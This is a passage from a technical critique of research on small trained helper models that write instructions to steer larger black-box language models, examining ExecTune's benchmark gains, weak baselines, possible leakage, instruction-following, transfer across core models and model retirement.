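Lingam and colleagues conclude that training the helper for both executability and success is critical when the core model is a black box. ExecTune scores highest on every benchmark, and the HumanEval results are their best evidence. Solved examples helped on KodCode but hurt on HumanEval, and the outcome-only helper beat the fine-tuned one on KodCode but fell behind it on HumanEval. Both methods seem to have produced habits that suited only KodCode. What ExecTune's helper learned carried over, since it raised the core model's score by 15.3 points on KodCode and 18.3 on HumanEval.

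HumanEval and KodCode are fairly similar, though, since both use unit tests to check short Python programs. HumanEval has also been public since 2021, and the untrained helper solves 71% of it but only 47% of KodCode, while the core model does about equally well on both. The helper's original training may therefore have included some HumanEval problems.

### How much of the difference could be chance

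The closest rival to ExecTune is outcome-only training. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

| Benchmark | Problems | ExecTune's lead | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 8.95 points | 1.20 | 7.4 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.58 points | 3.82 | 3.0 |
| KodCode | 200 | 4.71 points | 3.86 | 1.2 |

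Chance alone would produce a lead of two standard errors or more, in either direction, about 5% of the time. The GSM8K and HumanEval leads are well beyond two standard errors, but the KodCode lead is not. The formula treats the two helpers' results as independent, but both helpers worked on the same problems, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller.

The helpers may have been tested on slightly different sets of KodCode problems. The paper describes 200 test problems, but five of the eight scores match a whole number of problems out of 198 and not out of 200. ExecTune's 84.00% matches 168 out of 200 and no whole number out of 198. This difference could hardly change the comparison with outcome-only training, but it could matter for ExecTune's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on KodCode, which is only 0.67 points, or about one problem.

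These standard errors also leave out differences between training runs. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different helpers from different random starts, and the paper has only one score for each method.

### The core model's low starting point on GSM8K

ExecTune's largest gain is on GSM8K, where the score rises by 22.67 points from a surprisingly low 70.89%. In Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the older Claude 3 Haiku scores 88.9% on GSM8K when it reasons step by step without solved examples.

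Anthropic gave no GSM8K score for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its *Model Card Addendum* puts the model well ahead of its predecessor on other maths tests. It scored 69.2% against 38.9% on MATH (competition problems) and 85.6% against 75.1% on MGSM (multilingual grade-school problems). Vals AI, which tests commercial models independently, measured 85.9% on MGSM. A model with these scores should not do 18 points worse on GSM8K than the one it replaced.

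The reported gains can be checked directly against a baseline from *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on text compression. In that paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.6% on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems without a helper. The same model scored 93.56% with ExecTune's trained helper.

ExecTune's test does not seem to have produced unusually high scores. There, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 33.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, below the 41.6% that Anthropic reports. The next table compares ExecTune's baselines with scores from elsewhere, including those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*.

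| Model alone | Benchmark | In ExecTune | Elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | GSM8K | 70.89 | 93.6 (Rinberg and colleagues) | 22.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GSM8K | 90.90 | 96.4 (Anthropic) | 5.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | HumanEval | 73.17 | 75.9 (Anthropic) | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 84.15 | 92.0 (Anthropic) | 7.9 |

Better prompting could therefore explain the whole GSM8K gain over the unaided core model. Even if Claude 3.5 Haiku were only as good as its predecessor, prompting would account for 18 of the 22.67 points.

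The reason for the low baseline is unclear. Lingam and colleagues list the prompts for runs with a helper but not for the core model alone. That prompt may have led the model to answer without working through the steps, or the exact-match scoring may have rejected right answers in an unexpected format. Either way, step-by-step instructions could raise the score without containing any useful advice.

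The untrained helper reached only 73.46%, so adding just any instruction was not enough. Training must have changed the instructions in some way that improved the core model's results in this set-up. But the change could have been as simple as more steps or a clearer layout, and a user could get the same effect by adding a sentence to the prompt.

On HumanEval, by contrast, the core model's baseline is within 3 points of Anthropic's figure, a gap of less than one standard error on 164 problems. ExecTune's gain is still 15.6 points, or nearly four standard errors, when measured from Anthropic's figure. A low baseline therefore cannot explain the gain, which makes this the strongest result in the paper.

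The claim that a cheap model with a helper surpasses Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. It holds against the paper's own baseline scores for Sonnet, but Sonnet leads by 2.8 points on GSM8K and half a point on HumanEval if we use Anthropic's published scores. Anthropic published no score for KodCode, and the margin there is the single problem mentioned above.

### The cost claims

Lingam and colleagues report that ExecTune improves accuracy by up to 9.2% over earlier methods and cuts inference cost by up to 22.4%. They also report that it comes within 1.7 points of Claude Sonnet 4 at 38% lower cost. In the paper's tables, ExecTune beats outcome-only training by 8.95, 4.71 and 11.58 points, none of which matches the 9.2% figure. The paper shows the costs behind the percentages only as points on a chart, and the abstract does not name the benchmark used for the comparison with Sonnet 4.

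If that benchmark is GSM8K, the gap may be larger than stated, because Rinberg and colleagues measured Sonnet 4 at 97.0%, 3.4 points above ExecTune. More importantly, the cheapest alternative to a helper on GSM8K is Claude 3.5 Haiku with a better prompt. It reaches the same accuracy without a second model to run or an instruction to read, so it would probably also cost less than ExecTune.

Inference cost also excludes training. With eight instructions per problem, each pass over KodCode's 800 training problems takes 6,400 calls to the core model, plus the teacher's work writing and revising instructions. Lingam and colleagues argue that this one-time cost matters little next to the recurring cost of a heavily used system. That seems right for a company with millions of similar requests, but much less so for a small one.

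### Whether the helper solves the problems itself

On GSM8K, the untrained helper alone scored 73.39%, slightly more than the core model it was guiding. The helper may therefore be working out the solution, with the core model only finishing it.

The helper's own accuracy is probably higher than 73%. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how Qwen3 models can either answer directly or first reason at length in a separate block. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), Qwen3-1.7B solved 65.25% of GSM8K problems with reasoning switched off and 87.00% with it on. ExecTune's published helper prompt, which is for coding, has the helper reason before it writes the strategy. If the maths helper works the same way, it could solve most of the test problems before writing its instruction, and training on GSM8K may have improved it further. Lingam and colleagues do not report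 the trained helper's accuracy on its own.

The leakage check would not catch most of this, because its judge checks for the final answer. In the earlier problem about the cost of 20 pens, the helper could write "20 pens make 5 packs, so multiply 5 by the price of a pack". The instruction could pass because the answer, $15, does not appear, even though it leaves the core model only one multiplication. The paper prints sample instructions for a programming problem but none for GSM8K, so readers cannot see how often this happens.

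The helper is a less likely source of the KodCode gains, because it solves far fewer of those problems than the core model does. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates what the two models could achieve by pooling their unaided abilities. Suppose that each fails independently of the other and that the core model always recognises a right solution when the helper supplies one. The pair then fails only where both would fail alone:

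pooled score = 1 − (1 − helper's score) × (1 − core model's score)

| Benchmark | Pooled score | ExecTune |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| KodCode | 83.6 | 84.0 |
| HumanEval | 92.3 | 91.5 |

The close match is partly a coincidence, because both assumptions favour pooling too much. Two models tend to fail on the same hard problems, and a core model will sometimes reject good code or accept bad code, so pooling the untrained models' abilities would realistically give less than ExecTune achieved. On the coding benchmarks, the helper therefore either became better at programming during training or learned to give advice that was more useful than its own attempts. Testing the trained helper alone would help distinguish these possibilities.

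### Whether the core model simply works harder

An instruction may also help by making the core model think for longer, whatever the instruction contains. Rinberg and colleagues measured an effect of this kind in a different procedure. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted a problem, asked ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and revised its work after the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 answered them. In a control condition, Haiku answered its own questions.

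On the GSM8K problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved, Haiku recovered 23.3% with Opus's answers and 19.1% with its own. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the figures were 37.9% and 36.4%. Most of the improvement on both sets therefore needed no knowledge from the stronger model. That share is probably smaller for ExecTune, because one instruction prompts much less rethinking than ten rounds of questions. It could be measured by comparing ExecTune's instructions with a generic instruction of equal length, but ExecTune's experiments lack this control.

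The experiments also don't measure how often the core model follows the instructions. The scores are equally consistent with a core model that carries out most of the instructions and with one that uses its own approach, as the prompt allows, and uses the instructions only as a reminder to be careful.

### Fine-tuning or the shaped reward

ExecTune's helper had two advantages over the outcome-only helper, the initial fine-tuning and the shaped reward. Lingam and colleagues don't report a helper that was given the same fine-tuning and then trained on outcomes alone, which would show what the reward contributed.

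Their scores do allow a rough estimate of how it would perform. On GSM8K, fine-tuning raised the untrained helper's score by 7.59 points and outcome-only training raised it by 11.15. If the two gains add up, a helper with both would reach 92.2%. Gains usually shrink as scores approach 100%, so the table also gives an estimate that adds the gains in log-odds.

| Benchmark | Adding the gains in points | Adding the gains in log-odds | ExecTune |
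|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.2 | 89.5 | 93.6 |
| KodCode | 83.5 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| HumanEval | 84.8 | 84.6 | 91.5 |

On KodCode, both estimates account for almost all of the gain without the shaped reward. On GSM8K, the first estimate leaves 1.4 points unexplained, which is within sampling error, while the second leaves 4.1, which is too large to attribute to sampling error. HumanEval has the largest remainder, nearly 7 points, but each estimate combines three noisy scores, and the remainder is no more than 1.5 standard errors. The shaped reward may well have helped, but the results can be explained without it. Fine-tuning could also make later training on outcomes more effective than either estimate assumes.

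Fine-tuning also gave ExecTune a source of knowledge that the outcome-only helper lacked. The teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores 97.7% on GSM8K in tests by Rinberg and colleagues, and it could see the solution when it wrote its strategies. A helper that imitates these strategies may learn some mathematics and programming as well as how to write instructions. This would be *distillation*, in which a small model learns a large one's skills from its outputs, and it would raise scores even if the instructions became no easier to follow.

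### The sample instructions

Lingam and colleagues also compare the instructions each helper wrote for the earlier problem of checking a reading list against a bookshelf. They describe the untrained and outcome-only helpers' advice as often generic or underspecified. They say the fine-tuned helper's advice can be verbose or offer competing directions, while ExecTune's is actionable and the most executable. The printed instructions do not fit this description well.

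| Helper | Length | Method suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23 words | None beyond restating the task |
| Outcome-only | 49 words | Python's "in" keyword, one title at a time |
| ExecTune | About 190 words | Set operations, the "in" operator or list methods |
| Fine-tuned | About 240 words | Convert both lists to sets and test for a subset |

ExecTune's instruction is nearly four times as long as the outcome-only helper's and lists three alternatives without specifying which to use. The outcome-only instruction gives one method and states what to return in each case. The paper's verbal definition of an executable instruction is one that the core model can parse and follow. By that definition, the outcome-only instruction seems at least as executable as ExecTune's. The fine-tuned helper's instruction is the longest, but it gives only one approach.

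The remark in ExecTune's instruction that the "gold solution" uses set intersection is also slightly misleading, and its wording is probably left over from the teacher. Set intersection finds the titles that two lists share, so the program would still need another comparison to check that none is missing. The fine-tuned helper recommends a direct subset test, which checks this in one step.

The instruction includes a small worked example and specifies that an empty reading list should return True, which a program might otherwise get wrong. These details could help the core model pass unit tests whichever method it uses, so they may explain ExecTune's coding scores better than the ease of following the instruction's method does.

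A single easy problem is weak evidence of how a helper usually writes instructions, even though the paper calls the problem representative. The paper also shows only the instructions for this problem and omits the programs the core model wrote in response.

### What the results establish

The scores are good evidence that ExecTune's full recipe produced a better helper than the rival methods did in this setup, at least on GSM8K and HumanEval. The HumanEval result is also fairly good evidence that a small trained helper can improve a larger core model on problems from outside the helper's training set. On GSM8K, the helper may have only made up for a poor prompt.

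The cause of the gains remains undecided, and four additional tests would go a long way towards settling it:

1. Run Claude 3.5 Haiku on GSM8K with a step-by-step prompt, with and without the trained helper. This takes 2,638 calls and would show whether any of the 22.67 points survive.
2. Test the trained helpers alone on all three benchmarks, which needs no calls to the core model.
3. Train a helper by fine-tuning followed by outcome-only training, to isolate the shaped reward.
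4. Score the HumanEval programs written with and without instructions for whether they do what the instructions say. There are only 328 of them, and the difference between the two rates would be the first direct measurement of what ExecTune's training did to following.

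## Whether the helper controls the core model, and when steering fails

ExecTune's scores don't show whether its core models followed the helper's instructions. Three tasks by Asawa and colleagues give better evidence, because the core model can get information about what a good answer looks like only from the helper.

### Hidden preferences

In each task, as in the earlier *Frankenstein* example, the core model, GPT-4o mini, receives a person's name and something to write, but no description of the person's taste. The helper also starts without this information and learns each person's taste only from the rewards.

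| Task | What the person prefers | Result with the trained helper |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, by length | A length between 10 and 1,000 words | 0.94 out of 1 |
| Reviews, by reading level | A level such as elementary school or college professor | 99.6% match |
| Worked maths solutions | Questions to the reader or none, one method or several | 0.948 out of 1 |

These results come closer than a maths score to measuring whether the core model follows instructions. A core model can often solve a maths problem without the instruction, but it has no other way to know that Matei wants a ten-word review and Alex wants a thousand-word one. The reward also measures the property that the instruction specifies, so if the helper specifies the right length, a review of that length both follows the instruction and succeeds at the task.

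A model can still earn some reward by luck, without knowing the preferred length. Asawa and colleagues repeated the length task with 100 people, whose preferred lengths they drew at random between 10 and 1,000 words. If those lengths are evenly spread, a writer who doesn't know who wants what does best by writing about 440 words for everyone, which earns 0.65 on average by a calculation that is not in the paper. GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 alone and 0.85 with the trained helper. About 0.2 of the reward with the helper therefore depended on information that only the instructions contained.

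A worked solution earns 1 for matching both of a student's tastes, 0.4 for matching one and 0 for matching neither, so any fixed style would average 0.45 over the four kinds of student. An average score of 0.948 means that at least 91% of the solutions matched both.

Copying a sample review like the one in Matei's instruction cannot explain all of this. Alex wants 1,000 words, and the helper's prompt limits its advice to three or four sentences, too few for a sample of that length. The helper's instruction for Alex specified a "3-4 sentence review" before training and a 1,000-word review after training.

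Asawa and colleagues also gave the core model a fixed prompt that listed everyone's true preference. With 100 people, this scored 0.63, almost the same as giving the core model no information. The core model apparently failed to use the list, whereas a short instruction about the right person worked. So the form of an instruction can matter a good deal, apart from the information in it.

None of this is evidence for executability training, because this helper was trained only on outcomes. On these tasks, the two kinds of training have nearly the same goal, since the helper can raise the score only by getting the core model to act on its instruction. The core model's prompt also told it to follow the guidance, which ExecTune's core prompt does not do.

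The evidence covers only a narrow kind of control, over length, reading level and presentation. Most models will change these on request, and nothing in these tasks would lead the core model to resist. The scores also compare the output with the hidden preference, not with the instruction. A simple fix would be to give the core model Alex's instruction for Matei's review and see whether it writes 1,000 words.

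### Advice that makes results worse

A helper can influence the core model and still do damage. The first four rows below come from Asawa and colleagues, and the last two from Agrawal and colleagues, who trained helpers with eight billion parameters and tested them on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of tasks that require calling software tools over several turns.

| Measure and core model | Alone | Untrained helper | Trained helper |
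|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations correct, GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Software issues resolved, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Steps per software issue, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Translation score, GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Tool-use tasks completed, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.8% | 56.1% | 67.8% |
| Tool-use tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.9% | 54.2% | 63.1% |

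The tax test has only 25 problems, and the scores are consistent with five runs over them, so the loss of 12.8 points is about three problems per run. The helper commented on a draft the core model had already written, so the warning sign is the number of correct drafts that become wrong after the comment. Some of the loss may come from revising at all, which could be tested by asking the core model to revise without a comment.

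On the software issues, the untrained helper cut the number of steps by more than a quarter, but the core model also fixed fewer issues. Tracking speed alone would have hidden this drop, so the warning sign is a secondary measure that improves while success falls. The helper clearly influenced the core model here, since adding a request for efficiency to the agent's own prompt made no distinguishable difference. Training the helper recovered all of the lost fixes and gave up only a little of the speed.

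The trained helper's advice was also easier to check. For a bug in a property called "statistics", the untrained helper wrote a four-part plan with a guess at the fix. The trained helper's advice was to inspect the property first and run one specific search command. A log would show whether the agent ran that command, although a capable agent might have searched for the same word without the advice.

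Advice that is sound in general can also cause errors when the core model follows it. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained a helper to advise Qwen3-4B on writing database queries. Accuracy rose from 40.04% to 43.11%. The advice usually hurt because the core model applied a directive where it didn't fit, for instance by joining a table the query didn't need.

### When the core model already knows the subject

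Advice may also have no effect on success. Asawa and colleagues trained a helper for 20 passes on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found no significant improvement in GPT-4o mini's accuracy. They conclude that the helper had nothing useful to learn.

The worked-solutions task uses problems from the same benchmark, with the same core model and the same kind of helper. The helper reliably changed how the core model presented its solutions, but accuracy stayed essentially the same. Steering and uplift can therefore each occur without the other. Testing the helper alone before training takes little compute and can predict a null result like the one on MATH-500. If the helper solves almost none of the problems that the core model gets wrong, it probably can't improve accuracy much.

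The helper has less room to improve results when the core model is stronger. In the translation task, the model translates sentences into English from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The score measures how closely the characters in the translation match a reference, and a human expert scores 51.6. Asawa and colleagues trained the helper with GPT-4o mini and then used it with other core models.

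| Core model | Alone | With the helper | Share of the gap to the human expert closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 30% |

The gain for GPT-5 is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03) but small. Limited room for improvement explains only part of the decline, because the helper also closed a smaller share of the gap.

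The helper also narrows the spread of the three core models' scores from 13 points to less than 3. Perhaps the helper learned a good deal of Kalamang in training and the core models mostly pass on its translations. Scoring the helper's own translations would test this. If they score about 46, the task is a case of leakage and provides little evidence about steering.

A stronger core model can gain more than a weaker one. On the tax problems, the helper trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, a larger gain than it gave GPT-4.1 mini. The gain seems to depend on whether the core model already has the knowledge or catches the errors itself. The reported tax gain also differs between versions of the paper. On the conference website, the abstract by Asawa and colleagues reports a 71% improvement for GPT-5, while the full paper reports 27.4% for GPT-5.2. A 71% relative gain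 is possible only from a starting score below 59%, so the two percentages reflect different baselines as well as different models.

### Who decides when to advise

When Asawa and colleagues let the core model decide when to consult the helper, frontier models seldom did. A low number of calls is a warning sign because it leaves little steering to measure, regardless of the system's score.

Agrawal and colleagues let the helper choose whether to give advice before each response by the core model. In one training run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of turns on which the helper declined rose from 23.8% early in training to 43.5% late in training. A helper that has learned when to withhold advice interferes less, but the rate at which the core model follows advice must then be calculated only from turns on which the helper gave some.

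A third option is a separate rule for when to consult. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) learns such a rule for a weaker model that can consult a stronger one. The rule recovers 44% to 81% of the performance gap between the two models at less than half the cost of using the stronger model throughout. The paper's failure analysis still lists uptake of the advice as something to improve, so well-timed advice does not ensure that the model uses it.

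Commercial products use this arrangement too. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* lets a fast, cheap model consult a more capable one mid-task. According to its documentation, the benefit shrinks as the cheaper model becomes more capable. A small helper that advises a frontier model has a harder job because it usually knows less than the model it advises.

### Robustness and control pull apart

Asawa and colleagues report, as an advantage, that a helper trained for one task does no harm on others. GPT-4o mini was about as accurate on MATH-500 with helpers trained on review length or worked solutions as it was alone. A core model from the GPT-5 family also kept its scores on maths, translation and a coding benchmark with a helper trained on review length. Asawa and colleagues had expected frontier models to "correctly ignore the irrelevant advice".

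Ignoring irrelevant advice protects accuracy, but it also means the core model determines which instructions it follows. If it can ignore a note about review length because the task is algebra, it can also ignore an unusual but valid method and use its default method instead. Some of the coding agents discussed earlier similarly reproduced a bug even though their plan omitted that step.

The accuracy scores don't establish that the core models ignored the advice, though. A model could follow advice to keep its solution short and still get the right answer. Comparing solution lengths with and without the advice would test whether the models followed it.

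The protection also doesn't seem to extend to bad advice about the task itself. Untrained helpers lowered the tax scores of GPT-4.1 mini. They also slightly lowered the tool-use scores of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Agrawal and colleagues label the advice as optional and tell the core model to "use it only when helpful". On four other benchmarks, the untrained helper reduced Claude's average from 70.4 to 67.2. A core model may reject irrelevant advice more easily than advice that is relevant but wrong.

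How closely the core model should follow the helper depends on how good the helper's instructions are. Suppose 80% of them are good, and following a good one helps as much as following a bad one hurts. A core model that ignores half of the bad instructions and a fifth of the good ones avoids a loss on 10% of tasks but misses a gain on 16%, so following every instruction would be better. If only 60% of the instructions were good, ignoring them at the same rates would avoid a loss on 20% of tasks and miss a gain on 12%, so following every instruction would be worse.

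A user can't set these habits directly, and they may change when the company updates the model. A possible compromise is to divide the instruction into binding directives and optional suggestions, though this would need testing. For example, the core model would have to meet the word limit but could choose its own method. The evaluator could then report a following rate for the directives and uplift for the suggestions.

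### Newer core models

Two studies from autumn 2026 show that a small helper can still improve much newer core models. Agrawal and colleagues compared outcome-only training with their own method, which adds corrections drawn from failed runs. On BFCL-v3, helpers trained only on outcomes raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score by 3.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 4.0, while helpers trained with their method raised the scores by 10.0 and 8.2. They trained each kind of helper three times, so these results are less likely than ExecTune's to reflect a single lucky run.

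A single optimised prompt, with no helper, raised Claude's score by 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 points for a helper trained only on outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as its own adviser reached 60.4%, more than the outcome-only helper's 58.9%. A second opinion from an equally capable model may improve results as much as a small helper trained only on outcomes, though it costs more.

The method includes a rough test of whether advice matters. After a run, the helper compares the log-probability of the core model's recorded response with and without the advice, then averages the difference over the response's tokens. The resulting score is much like the hint reliance described earlier.

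The researchers repeat the calculation with advice written for other tasks and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the absolute values of those scores. Training then uses a correction to issued advice only if the original advice scored above the threshold. Selecting corrections this way beat choosing the same number at random by 2.5 to 4.9 points. In one run, only 32.2% of the advice considered late in training passed the threshold.

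The probabilities behind that figure come from the helper, not the core model, so the figure does not show that the core model would have responded in much the same way without most of this advice. Agrawal and colleagues state that the score is not a measured effect on behaviour. It also covers only advice that a reviewing model had flagged for correction. The score is most useful as a quick way to choose cases for a proper test, in which the core model runs again without the advice.

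One of their examples comes close to such a test. A user asks an agent to book a flight within a budget and says any travel class will do. Without a helper, Gemini 3.7 Flash asks which class the user wants and never books. With a helper, it receives the exact booking command, including economy class, and runs it. Gemini's behaviour changed as the instruction specified, though the helper had done most of the reasoning. The researchers chose the example from a small sample of long tasks that the advised system had solved before, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

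Koyluoglu worked with a proprietary financial research agent that already led a public benchmark of 220 expert-written questions. With a helper of eight billion parameters, the agent's answers met 56.6% of the grading criteria, up from 52.9%. The agent's own high-effort setting reached 56.0% but cost $1.81 per question, compared with $1.14 with the helper. Each condition was run only once, so the 0.6-point difference is too small to rank the two.

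This helper has an unusually strong safeguard against leakage. It chooses from a fixed list of 103 directives, such as covering every company the question names, and can't write free text about the answer. In a test where the teacher model chose the directives, leaving them out removed the whole gain on the most important criteria (69.3% with them, 62.6% without them and 63.0% with no advice at all). Copied answers can't explain this gain because the directives contain no names, dates or values. Testing directives chosen for a different question would show whether the choice matters or whether any such reminder helps.

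The same study suggests that weaker core models need more specific instructions. In a simulated shop, Qwen3-4B often bought the right product in the wrong size or colour. Telling it to inspect every option button did not help, but naming the exact button to click raised its score by 8.9 points in validation. With the full advice, perfect purchases rose from 3.8% to 23.2%. This is fairly good evidence that the core model followed the advice, because it seldom chose all the options correctly by itself. However, most of the improvement did not require a trained helper, because a simple program can copy the options from the customer's request, and those options alone raised the rate to 19.4%.

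### Moving a helper to another core model

Training with a cheap core model and then switching to an expensive one saves money only if the instructions still work. The review-length helper, trained with GPT-4o mini, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reward from 0.433 to 0.836, compared with the 0.94 it reached with GPT-4o mini. If every review within a setup missed its target length by the same proportion, these rewards would correspond to errors of 131% for Claude alone, 20% for Claude with the helper and 6% for GPT-4o mini with the helper.

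A lower score after a move doesn't necessarily mean that the new core model follows instructions less well. If the original core model wrote 800 words whenever it was asked for 1,000, outcome-only training would teach the helper to ask for 1,250. A second core model that followed instructions exactly would then write 1,250 words and score only 0.80. The two trained instructions that Asawa and colleagues print specify roughly the true lengths, so they show no sign of this problem, but comparing requested with actual lengths would settle whether it occurs.

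Transfer also worked on software issues, with smaller gains than the paper's abstract suggests. In both versions of the abstract, the helper reduces Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 24.6%, but the results section shows a drop from 31.7 to 26.3, or 17%. The 24.6% figure matches Gemini 2.5 Flash, the core model used in training, whose steps fell from 19.1 to 14.4. With GPT-5, the same helper cut the average from 8.1 steps to 7.1 and left the share of resolved issues about the same.

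Agrawal and colleagues swapped helpers between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In both directions, their transferred helper beat a transferred outcome-only helper by 3.1 points but did worse than one trained for the receiving model. They conclude that transfer does not replace training for a specific core model. This fits the earlier finding that different models agree fairly well, but not completely, on which strategies work.

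### When the core model disappears

A company that sells access to a model can also withdraw it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives these retirement dates for the models in ExecTune's experiments:

| Model | Role in ExecTune | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Stronger model for comparison | 28 October 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Core model for maths | 19 February 2026 |
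| Claude 3 Haiku | Core model for programming | 20 April 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Teacher | 30 November 2026 |

ExecTune appeared in April 2026, and by the end of that month neither of its core models was available on Anthropic's own platforms. Cloud companies set their own retirement dates. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* page, for example, gives 23 August 2026 for Claude 3 Haiku. The missing GSM8K comparison, with a better prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku, is now possible only on a platform that still offers that model. The same limit applies to the review-length result on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

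Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, names a replacement and advises customers to test it well before the retirement date. For both Haiku models, the replacement is Claude Haiku 4.5. Someone who relies on a trained helper would need to do the following:

1. Run the new core model alone. If it does as well as the old pair, the helper may no longer be worth keeping.
2. Run it with the old helper, and measure following as well as success.
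3. If either has dropped, collect new training examples. ExecTune's examples are instructions that the *old* core model succeeded with, so they may not suit the new one.
4. Repeat the reinforcement learning, because both the task reward and the unaided baseline in ExecTune's reward come from runs of the core model. The format check and the judge of the instruction's text can stay the same.
5. Test the new pair on tasks that played no part in training.

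The cost depends mostly on the price of each run. Koyluoglu ran the financial agent 7,276 times, using four strategies on each of 1,819 training questions. At about $1 and four minutes each, repeating these runs for a new core model would cost roughly $7,300 and take 485 hours of running time, though many can run in parallel. Some of the old advice might carry over. Directives that describe what a good answer needs are probably less tied to one core model than directives that correct what that model tends to miss, but Koyluoglu did not measure this.

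An API change can make a test impossible to repeat exactly. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings, which adjust how random a model's output is, from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Evaluators can still run each task several times, but they can no longer match the randomness of an earlier test. If executability depends on the protocol as well as the model, as Liang and colleagues define it, a following rate measured under the old settings is only a rough guide to the rate under the new ones.

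### What to show before claiming control

The failures above suggest a list of evidence that a claim of control should include:

1. *A target the core model cannot guess.* A program should draw it at random for each task.
2. *Following, scored against the instruction.* The scorer should not know whether the answer was right, and the results should include the unprompted following rate.
3. *Swapped instructions.* When the task stays the same and the instruction changes, the output should change to match.
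4. *The helper's own score.* This, together with instructions stripped of partial results, shows whether the core model is only passing on the helper's work.
5. *Several kinds of directive.* At least one kind should go against the core model's habits, and each needs its own following rate.
6. *Two prompts for the core model.* One should require it to follow the instruction and the other should leave it free. The difference shows how much of the control comes from the prompt and how much from the helper's wording.
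7. *Some bad instructions.* Harmless but mistaken directives reveal whether the core model obeys, corrects or ignores them, which accuracy on good instructions cannot show.
8. *A named model version, a date and a second core model.* Without these, nobody can tell whether the result applies to the model now in use.

The review-length task meets most of the first requirement, although each person's preference stays fixed across tasks. It could easily meet the second and third, because counting words is enough to score whether the core model followed an instruction. Instructions about methods, the kind ExecTune's helper writes, would take more work.
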